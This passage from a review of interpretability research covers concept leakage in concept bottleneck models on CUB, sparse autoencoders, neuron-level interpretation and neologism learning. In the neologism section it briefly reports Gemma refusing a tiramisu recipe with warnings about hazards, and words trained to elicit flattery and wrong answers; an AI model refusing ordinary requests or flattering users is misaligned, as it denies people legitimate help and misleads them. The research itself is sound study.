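
$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{1}{H(y)}\,\max\big\{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y),\ 0\big\}$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and the mutual information $I$ is how much knowing the concept or its score reduces that uncertainty. In the digit task, $I(c_i; y)$ is zero, so any information about the answer in the score counts as leakage. A companion measure, interconcept leakage, compares the mutual information between two scores with that between the two true concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses both measures to study how leakage relates to errors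 in detecting concepts.

A score can leak information even when its CTL is zero. Suppose a true concept carries 0.5 bits of information about the answer, while its score tracks something unrelated to the concept that carries 0.4 bits. The score's information minus the concept's is negative, so CTL is zero, even though everything the score contributes is leakage.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by asking what the scores add once the true concepts are known:

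$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

One method estimates leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the model's concept scores, then comparing how well the two predict the answer. On synthetic data, the estimates generally fell as the real leakage was reduced. But they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The estimates are therefore better for comparing models under the same procedure than for measuring how much a particular model leaks.

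### What CUB's labels can support

Much of the evidence about bottleneck models comes from one dataset. *Measuring What Matters* surveyed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the CUB bird photographs and 22 used AwA2, the next most common dataset. In October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues published *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, a detailed audit to find out whether models identify birds from the named concepts or from something else.

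Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give every photograph of a species the same concept labels. These match the original labels for individual photographs in about 82% of cases. The figure rises only to 84% when the annotators were sure of their answers, so hesitant annotators are not the main cause of the mismatches. The vote erases differences within a species, and some features are hidden in particular photographs. Annotators also make mistakes, such as labelling the tail in a picture that shows only the head.

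In about 64% of the mismatches, the annotator saw a feature that the species label marks as absent. In the rest, the species label marks a feature as present but the annotator did not. About 20% of species labels are "present", so for roughly a third of those labels, the annotator did not mark the feature as present in the photograph.

A model can therefore reach high concept accuracy without looking at any of the features, because the species determines all the labels and recognising it is enough to get every concept right. Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that follows the visible evidence would match the species labels only about 82% of the time, while the standard models they trained reach 95%. The true figure for such a model is probably somewhat higher than 82%, because some mismatches are annotator errors that a good model would not repeat. But a model can't see a hidden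 leg, so part of the 95% must come from recognising the species or other correlated features.

Saralajew and colleagues next tested how well the concepts identify a bird without its image. They trained several classifiers on the true concept labels of individual photographs. The best, a small neural network, identified the right species 37.5% of the time, far above the 0.5% expected from guessing but far below the 70% or more that published models achieve.

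They call this figure the centre of a "reference band", not a ceiling, for good reasons. Each photograph's labels come from one worker, and cleaner labels would probably support higher accuracy. A yes-or-no label also omits detail that a model can legitimately see, such as a beak's exact length. The figure also depends on the amount of training data, which was only about 24 photographs per species. An accuracy of 70% therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores its concepts, but the concept labels alone don't explain it.

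### Where the extra accuracy comes from

A model could get the extra accuracy by bypassing its concept scores. To test this, Saralajew and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the species from the scores alone and compared the probes' predictions with the models' own. They tested a standard joint bottleneck and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a vector but shows the user a single score computed from it.

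| Model | Training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | Species | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept embedding model | Species | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Standard bottleneck | Individual photographs | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept embedding model | Individual photographs | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With labels for individual photographs, the embedding model is 15 points more accurate than its visible scores allow. A probe on its internal vectors reached 68.6%, so the missing information is in those vectors, which users don't see. This supports the criticism in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) that embedding models tend to amplify leakage. The 3.6-point gap for the standard bottleneck is weaker evidence, because its final layer was trained together with the rest of the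 model, while the probe was trained afterwards.

The last column shows why rounding does not always fix the problem. With species labels, rounding barely lowers accuracy, because the pattern of yes and no answers already identifies the species.

The scores can also contain information that doesn't come from the named feature. Saralajew and colleagues tested this by limiting how much of the photograph each score could use. They used BagNets, image networks whose features each depend on only a small square patch, and scored each concept by its highest match in any patch. They trained the models on concept labels alone, froze the scores and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from them.

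| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting features to patches of 33 × 33 pixels, each about 2% of the image, lowered species accuracy by 29 points, so most of the information about species seems to come from the wider view. But part of the drop occurred because small patches show shapes and patterns less well, and concept accuracy fell too. A BagNet also differs from a ResNet-50 in more than patch size, as Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge.

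They note that 42.8% is close to the 37.5% that the true labels support. This agreement is not strong evidence, because a series that runs from 72% to 16% has to pass 37%. The same model trained on labels for individual photographs reached only 25%.

Training on the species task also adds information to the concept scores. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species, the accuracy of predicting species from those scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%, which is lower than a model would get by marking every concept "absent".

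### Heads that stand in for tails

With small patches, researchers can check where a score comes from, because they know exactly which patch matched best. Saralajew and colleagues measured how often that patch was within about 34 pixels of the right body part in a 224-pixel image.

| Part the concept describes | Trained on species labels | Trained on individual photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Head or beak | 80% | 59% |
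| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

When every bird of a species had the same concept labels, the model mostly used the head to predict features of the body, wings and tail. This works because the head is the best guide to the species, and the species determines the label for the tail. Labeling each photograph individually weakens the shortcut because two birds with the same head can then have different tail labels.

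The test covers only features that are visible and that the model correctly predicts as present, so it doesn't show what causes false alarms. Tails and legs are also small and easy to miss. A stricter test avoids some of this difficulty by comparing parts that share a description, such as a white wing and a white belly, and checking whether the patch is closer to the right one. Chance is 50%, and the result was 52% with species labels and only slightly higher, at 57%, with the better individual labels.

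### Hiding the relevant body part

If a score for "grey forehead" depends on the forehead, hiding the head should lower it. In *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) show a photograph in which removing the whole head only changed the score from 86.4% to 82.7%. They also drew a 90 × 90 pixel box around the point that a saliency map marked as most important for each concept. For standard bottlenecks built on eight different networks, the box contained the right body part between 11.7% and 26.2% of the time. This is roughly what random placement would achieve, since the box covers 16% of a 224 × 224 pixel image. The low rates may be partly due to errors in the saliency maps, which only approximate what a network uses.

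Hiding parts of the image avoids that problem. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024), Raman and colleagues blacked out either the part a concept describes or an unrelated part, and measured the average change in the concept's score. They ran this test on CUB, everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, and synthetic images in which the shape at one position is unrelated to the shapes elsewhere.

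| Dataset | Model | Relevant part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Standard bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | Standard bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Synthetic | Standard bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic | Concept embedding model | 0.380 | 0.355 |

On CUB, the choice of which part to hide makes almost no difference. In one example, the model still predicts the tail's colour when the tail is hidden, presumably from the body or head. The standard bottleneck does much better on the synthetic images, where no other part of the picture helps predict the concept, so correlated features in the bird data probably explain much of its failure. Correlated features can't explain the embedding model's result, because it responds to both kinds of masking even when the concepts are independent.

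Passing a masking test doesn't prove that a score is local either. For the same synthetic bottleneck, Raman and colleagues searched for and found changes outside the relevant region that moved a score across its entire range. These worst-case changes wouldn't occur by accident. Training on more varied combinations of concepts made scores steadier under ordinary changes to the rest of the image.

Saralajew and colleagues blurred parts instead of blacking them out, and added random areas as a control. For the embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score by 0.034, an unrelated part by about 0.031 and a random area by 0.017. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user watching the concept scores would see almost no change in them when the prediction changed. Probabilities close to 1 can hide some movement, since a fall from 0.999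 to 0.98 cuts the odds twentyfold. But this doesn't help the user, who sees the probability rather than the odds.

The 33-pixel model responded much more, with an average drop of 0.437 on its wider scale from −1 to 1. But this average obscures the head shortcut, because hiding the head lowered head concept scores by 0.755, while hiding another part lowered the scores for that part's concepts by only 0.135.

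Models that get their labels from vision-language models have the same problem. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) shows that saliency maps from such models can cover irrelevant regions or several body parts at once. According to Saralajew and colleagues, it also found that the models' scores kept 87–90% of their value after the relevant region was deleted.

Inferring a hidden feature can be reasonable. A birdwatcher who sees a crow's head can be confident that its tail is black. But the inference misleads a user who takes "black tail" as a report of what is visible, and it can be wrong when the bird is unusual. If a crow has a white tail, a model that uses only the head will still predict a black one.

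Bottlenecks can learn to score a concept from the relevant part of the image, but this requires more annotation. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) trains a bottleneck on marked regions as well as concept labels. For regions smaller than 1% of the image, its evidence fell in the right place 83.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% to 52.1% for three other bottlenecks. Localisation became much worse when the researchers removed the region training but kept the same design.

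### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because real concept vocabularies are nearly always incomplete and a model without leakage would be too inaccurate to use. For example, an animal classifier with no concept for "scales" can recognise reptiles reliably only if information about scales gets through in some other way.

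Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Let $X$ be the input, $Y$ the answer and $C$ the true concepts. Each concept's representation $\hat{C}_i$ must divide into a named part $\bar{C}_i$, which changes when a user corrects the concept, and a remainder $R_i$. The conditions are

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C)$$

$$I(Y; \bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i})$$

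where $R$ is all the remainders together and $-i$ means every concept except $i$. The first condition requires the remainders to hold everything useful that the vocabulary misses. The second requires each named part to contribute as much as the true concept would. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* takes a similar position in a 2025 discussion of leakage, but adds that information about one concept in another concept's score is always undesirable.

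To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for errors that remain after every concept has been corrected. The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. A bottleneck with 500 additional unnamed values reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without them. The two predicted the concepts about equally well, and the larger model benefited more from corrections. Without the penalty, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

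This is convincing evidence that leakage and useful corrections can coexist. The claim that the leaky model is just as interpretable is less convincing. It rests partly on the largest weights for each species, where an average of 4.31 of the top five matched those of the non-leaky model, compared with 4.45 between two non-leaky models trained from different random starts. But many small weights can outweigh a few large ones. For example, 500 weights of 0.05 add up to 25, while five weights of 1 add up to 5. The 26 points of extra accuracy depend on unnamed values, which a list of the top five concepts doesn't reveal.

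Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete set of concepts can't fully explain a non-leaky model's predictions either. This seems to confuse explaining the task with explaining the model. Those concepts can't explain why a bird belongs to its species, but the model's prediction, right or wrong, follows entirely from its concept scores.

Whether CUB's vocabulary is incomplete depends on whether the labels describe species or individual photographs. Espinosa Zarlenga treats the full set of 112 concepts as complete because each species has its own combination of labels, while Saralajew and colleagues consider it incomplete because the features visible in individual photographs support only about 37% accuracy. They agree that some leakage can be useful, but want to know where it comes from before crediting the concepts with a model's accuracy.

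The knee x-ray model of Koh and colleagues has no concept for cysts. Leakage of information about a cyst would be useful if an unnamed value carried that information and the "bone spurs" score depended only on spurs. It would be misleading if the cyst raised the "bone spurs" score. A radiologist who saw no spurs and corrected that score to "absent" would then also remove the information about the cyst, which could make the predicted grade less accurate.

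Testing the model on X-rays that show a cyst but no spurs would distinguish the two cases. The "bone spurs" score should stay low, hiding the cyst should leave it unchanged, and correcting the score should not make the grade worse. Holding the unnamed values constant would also show the radiologist how many grades depend on them and are therefore only partly explained by the named concepts. Existing studies each supply part of this evidence. Saralajew and colleagues tested where scores come from, but not the effect of corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga did test corrections, but relied on accuracy and weights, which can't show whether a score responds to the feature it is named after.

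## Concepts discovered without a human list

The explanations so far all start from concepts that a person listed in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. It is a separate network that learns a dictionary of recurring patterns from the activations of the network under study, without labels or negative examples. This removes part of the analyst's influence, but someone still has to set the dictionary's size, limit how many patterns are active at once, choose the training data and name the patterns.

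### How a sparse autoencoder works

A small example comes from Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*. Sharma took an image classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft and recorded its activations for 49 patches of each photograph. Each patch gives a vector $x$ of 768 numbers. The SAE turns this vector into 8,192 numbers, $z$, and then tries to rebuild the original from them:

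$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each of the 8,192 numbers shows how active one dictionary item is, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that this item adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x}, x) + \lambda\,\mathrm{mean}(|z|)$$

The first term of the training loss penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in the dictionary, so the SAE learns to rebuild each patch from a few items. Sharma's SAE captured 99.8% of the variation in new activations. One item responds mostly to the struts between a biplane's wings. Another responds only on the Boeing 737, to the rear landing gear and sometimes the area around the engine, a combination that has no ordinary name.

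The setting $\lambda$ works like a cut-off. Suppose the activations consist of a single item's direction, of length 1, with strength $a$. In the common form of the loss, the SAE chooses the item's value $z$ to minimise

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

The minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that number is negative. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a property with a strength of 1 gets a value of 0.9, and one with a strength of 0.05 gets zero. The analyst's choice of $\lambda$ can therefore remove a weak property from the explanation even if the network uses it.

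The analyst also decides which items to show. Sharma ranked the items by how strongly they responded to their top 50 patches, inspected the first 100, and picked eight "visually interpretable" ones for further tests. That is sensible for a demonstration, but eight of 8,192 items, picked because they look like aircraft parts, can't show how much of the dictionary fits human words. The choice of method gives the analyst more freedom. The software library *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) offers 15 ways to learn concepts from a language model and three ways to interpret them, which makes 45 combinations, not counting different settings.

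### Small dictionaries miss items and large ones merge them

Some researchers hoped that these choices would stop mattering once the dictionary was large enough, because the SAE would then converge on the network's true concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of items canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no item breaks down into smaller ones).

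To test completeness, the researchers compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items. Their method, SAE stitching, moves items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. If adding an item lowers the error, the smaller dictionary was missing the item's information, and the item is "novel". If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice, so the researchers remove the item's counterparts from the smaller dictionary when they add it.

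Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted items by cosine similarity. An item counted as novel if its similarity to every item in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 items in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the closest items in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of about 0.3. On text where this item is active, the smaller SAE's error rises by 0.59, from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's error rises by 0.29.

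An analyst using the 768-item dictionary could therefore never report "make sure" as a concept, just as an analyst without the label "bed" could never report beds. The average error kept falling as the dictionary grew, from 2.72 with 768 items to 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304. The distinction between novel and familiar items is partly a matter of judgement, since the researchers chose the thresholds, 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for a second model, Gemma 2 2B, after exploring the data. The drop in error doesn't depend on those thresholds.

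Larger dictionaries have a different fault. They can merge two concepts into one item, because the loss penalizes the sum of the items' values. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, $u$ and $s$, and an image of a blue square produces $u + s$. A small dictionary can reconstruct this with two items, each with a value of 1, so the sum is 2. A larger dictionary has room for a "blue square" item that points along $(u+s)/\sqrt{2}$, which can reconstruct $u + s$ alone with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty for the second is 29% lower.

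Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a large SAE might learn nine, one for each combination. An analyst who saw only the nine could wrongly conclude that the network treats a blue square as a single concept.

To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE", an SAE whose inputs are the directions in another SAE's dictionary, here one with 49,152 items for GPT-2. The meta-SAE had 2,304 items and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. An item for Albert Einstein split into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital "E". An item for rugby split into sports, Ireland and words that start with "R", among others.

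The researchers tested these breakdowns by asking GPT-4o-mini to pick the right item from five, given descriptions of its parts. It was right for 73% of 1,000 items, compared with 20% for guessing. The four wrong options were random, so a rough match was often enough. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, so the "Einstein" item may contain something specific to Einstein that its parts don't capture. The experiment is good evidence that many items in a large dictionary are composites, but it doesn't establish that the parts are the network's basic concepts, because a meta-SAE of another size would presumably produce other parts.

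The parts resembled the items that a small SAE finds by itself, which suggests that dictionaries of different sizes describe much of the same information at different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is right and advise analysts to try several and keep the one that works best for their task, such as removing a piece of knowledge from a model. They don't claim to know which size suits which task, and they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs. Their advice is practical, but it lets the analyst's purpose determine the concepts again, as when a person chose between "dog" and ten breeds.

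### Two runs with the same settings

An SAE starts training from random weights, which affect what it learns even when every setting is fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their starting weights. When SAEs with about 131,000 items were trained on activations from the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the items appeared in both runs. They found this instability in three language models and at several layers. SAEs with a penalty like the one above were more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the most active items and sets the rest to zero.

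The unshared items matter less than one might expect from their number. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each item was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Rebuilding the activations and preserving the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable items. The unstable items each contributed little, and most responded to rare details of spelling or wording.

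Gerasimov and colleagues also found that groups of unstable items can describe something stable. For example, a network might represent hue as a circle in a two-dimensional plane. One SAE could cover the plane with items for red, green and blue, and another with items for orange, turquoise and violet. The individual items would not match across runs, but both sets would span the same plane. Only the way each SAE divides up hue would be unstable. An analyst could safely report that the network represents hue, but not that it has a concept of turquoise.

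Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's items as a useful way to break down activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Their result supports this for individual items, but it is weaker evidence against the larger structures that several runs share.

### The return to individual neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons seemed impossible to name. The best-known example was a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons has to store unrelated concepts in the same neurons. In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

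In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Another 7% have two related jobs, and people don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, keeping its size and training data but adding later improvements in network design. In the last layer, 99–100% of the improved version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's.

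Using neurons involves fewer human choices than using SAEs, because neurons are already in the network and the analyst doesn't have to choose a dictionary size or a random starting point. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE items, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring SAEs.

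The analyst still decides what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on this decision and on how many weak activations the analyst includes. For example, one neuron activates most strongly for the Titanic and more weakly for other voyages and steam engines. An analyst could describe these as one broad concept or several narrow ones.

The neuron for cats and cars raises the same issue. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that this neuron responds to a V shape found in both. Describing the neuron with "V shape" instead of "cat" and "car" makes it appear to detect one thing rather than two unrelated things. The new description may well be correct, but almost any two things have something in common, so finding a shared feature is not enough to confirm it. A stronger test would check whether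 the neuron responds to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, and whether it stops responding to cats and cars when the V shape is hidden.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, avoids part of this difficulty by examining what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activates on prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. These prompts have little in common, but the neuron adds the name "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

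This figure and Cammarata's measure different things. A neuron that added "John" in some texts and "taxi" in others would have two jobs but would never add both words at once. The 1% figure therefore can't confirm that 90% of neuron poles have one main job.

Understanding single neurons is also different from understanding a whole model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical follow-up to the essay. This language model sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of its many "expert" sub-networks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, so the model relies mostly on a small share of these neurons for each token.

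*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted the neurons that each of 23 models needed when its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. It also means that a complete explanation of one predicted token could contain 286,000 named parts, and someone would have to decide which of them to mention.

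Other researchers are more sceptical. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% need not conflict, just as a person can know what most words in a language mean without reading much of its literature.

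### Automatic naming brings human words back

Dictionary items and neurons have numbers instead of names. People can't read through 100,000 of them, so researchers usually have a language model name them. Leask and colleagues, for example, showed GPT-4o-mini passages that activated an item to different degrees and asked for an explanation that fit them. Because the explanation is in English, this step reintroduces the human vocabulary that the SAE didn't use. That vocabulary now comes from the language model, whose tendencies also affect which similarities the explanation mentions.

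Researchers can test a name by checking whether it predicts activations it wasn't based on. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it, then gave the description to another model for three tests.

| Test | What the judge model does with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predicts whether a passage activates the neuron | 95% accuracy against random text |
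| Simulation | Predicts the neuron's strong activations token by token | Recovers 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off |
| Synthesis | Writes new text to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of text |

The detection score can be high even when a description is too broad, because the negative examples are random passages, which rarely include near misses. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado, and the test contains equal numbers of Colorado passages and random ones. If 10% of the random passages mention some other US state, the description "US states" would give the right answer for every Colorado passage and 90% of the random ones, or 95% overall. Testing it on passages about Wyoming or Utah would show that it is too broad.

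Simulation is a stricter test because the description has to predict how strong each activation is, and replacing the real activations with the predicted ones has to preserve the model's performance. But it covers only strong activations, so the name may not fit the weak ones. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds a concern about the choice of text. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail in unexpected situations, and anticipating what models do in those situations was one of the original aims of this research. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a version of this problem in BERT, where the same neuron seemed to have a different meaning in each text collection.

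Automatic names can also miss what a neuron does. The existing description of the "John" neuron, based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention John. The tool that Cammarata used sometimes reported that the Titanic neuron had unrelated functions, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. In both cases, the way someone had set up the naming made the neuron look harder to understand.

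Progress in interpretability is hard to measure over time. Cammarata recalls that a 2023 project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure. The gap between that figure and 90% comes partly from newer models, better naming tools and a different definition of "interpretable", and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

Imperfect neuron descriptions can still be useful. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an AI agent or a simple search picked neurons for detecting harmful text, using the neurons' descriptions, the passages that activate them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The descriptions evidently carry information about the neurons, though the chosen neurons miss some of what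 people mean by "harmful".

### Teaching a model new words

If researchers can only use existing words to name a model's concepts, they will give a concept that people don't have the name of the nearest one people do have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this is a basic problem for interpretability. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and people called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, such as "sentiment" with a small M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet explored.

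Hewitt and colleagues expect new words to reduce confirmation bias, because researchers like to find familiar, human-like concepts in networks and a familiar label makes it easy to stop checking. A good word also has a useful level of detail. "Thing" is so general that it conveys almost nothing, while a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would be so specific that people would hardly ever use it. They think a full list of a network's circuits would also be too specific to be useful.

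Their method is called neologism learning. The researcher adds a new word $w$ to a language model's vocabulary, along with an embedding $E_w$, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. The training examples consist of prompts $x$ that contain the new word, such as a question followed by "Give me a $w$ answer", each paired with a response $y_c$ that shows the concept and a response $y_r$ that doesn't. Training then solves

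$$\min_{E_w}\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

where $L$ is low when the model favours $y_c$ over $y_r$. Everything else in the model stays fixed, so its behaviour is exactly the same as before whenever the prompt doesn't contain the new word.

The word can convey a concept from people to the model or from the model to people. To learn what Gemma, a Google language model, treats as a good answer, Hewitt and colleagues had it score its own responses and trained a word on the contrast between the best and the worst. They then asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good in this sense. Gemma refused to give a recipe and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often the responses it scored lowest, so the researchers could learn something about its standard from the new word. The effect on scores was modest. They averaged 3.8 for "extremely good" requests and 3.2 for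 "extremely not good" ones.

### The plug-in test and machine-only synonyms

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the method more fully in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They taught the model Gemma-3-4B seven concepts, each with a new word and 2,100 training examples. They then asked the model what each word meant, either by requesting synonyms or by giving it 12 questions. A larger model condensed the answers to those questions into one long description.

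A model's account of its own behaviour may be wrong, so they checked it with a plug-in test. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the synonym or description and measured whether the model behaved the same way. The score is the share of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples that the wording closes:

$$\frac{\text{score with the wording} - \text{ordinary score}}{\text{score of the training examples} - \text{ordinary score}}$$

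| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Scores above 100% mean the wording had a stronger effect than the training examples, not necessarily a better one. The long description for "wrong answers" included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters. Such replies are wrong, but the test measures only how wrong they are, not whether they resemble the answers that defined the word.

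In an informal trial with one-sentence answers, Gemma was asked for synonyms of the new word and listed "lack". Asking the original model for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini-2.5-Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they reliably produce the behaviour even though people would see no connection.

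The effect of "lack" is real, but the evidence that only machines understand it is weak. A person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out. Some of the other synonyms seem to reflect the word whose embedding the new word started from more than what the model learned in training. The new word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single".

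### Would a long description do as well?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim discuss the objection that people already have all the words they need. People can combine familiar words without limit, and scientists routinely explain unfamiliar things this way. On this view, people should describe an unnamed machine concept in a paragraph instead of coining a word for it, and a concept that no paragraph could convey would be useless in an explanation.

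The plug-in results support this objection better than the averages suggest. Most of the difference between 92% and 83% comes from one concept, the frequent use of "like". Without it, the averages are 90% for the new word and 92% for the long description. Even for that concept, the problem was the model's self-description, since the English phrase "use the word 'like' very often" describes the behaviour well.

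But these seven concepts can't settle the matter, because the researchers created the training examples by describing each concept to a language model in English. A sufficient description therefore existed from the start. A fairer test would use a concept that came from a model. The follow-up study includes one, responses that Gemini would rate as more probable than a reference response. With a new word, Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. The new word clearly did better, but its training used far more data, and the comparison doesn't include a careful written description.

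Hewitt and colleagues reply mainly by appealing to convenience. They accept that a long description may be possible for any concept, but point out that without the word "house" people would have to describe one every time and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are useful, but it doesn't establish the claim in their title, that existing vocabulary can't be enough.

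A better reason to doubt a model's own descriptions comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which presents evidence that language models can report on only a privileged part of their internal representations, while a much larger volume of processing runs automatically. Asking a model what a new word means can reach only the reportable part. An outside observer who studies the activations could still describe the rest in ordinary words, but without the model's help.

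### Will machines and people end up with the same concepts?

New words would also be unnecessary if models' concepts and human concepts were converging. The argument for convergence is strongest for language models, which learn by predicting human text. Any distinction that people mark with words helps a model predict what they write next, so better training should bring the model's concepts closer to human ones. Networks that learn from images or games face the same objects and rules as people do, and a property that helps one good predictor will often help another. Today's mismatches would then reflect immature models, and analysts' existing vocabulary would fit each new generation better.

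Some of the evidence fits this view. AlphaZero learned chess without human games and still arrived at piece values close to those in beginners' books. The improved InceptionV1 became much easier to describe in human terms, although nobody had trained it for that.

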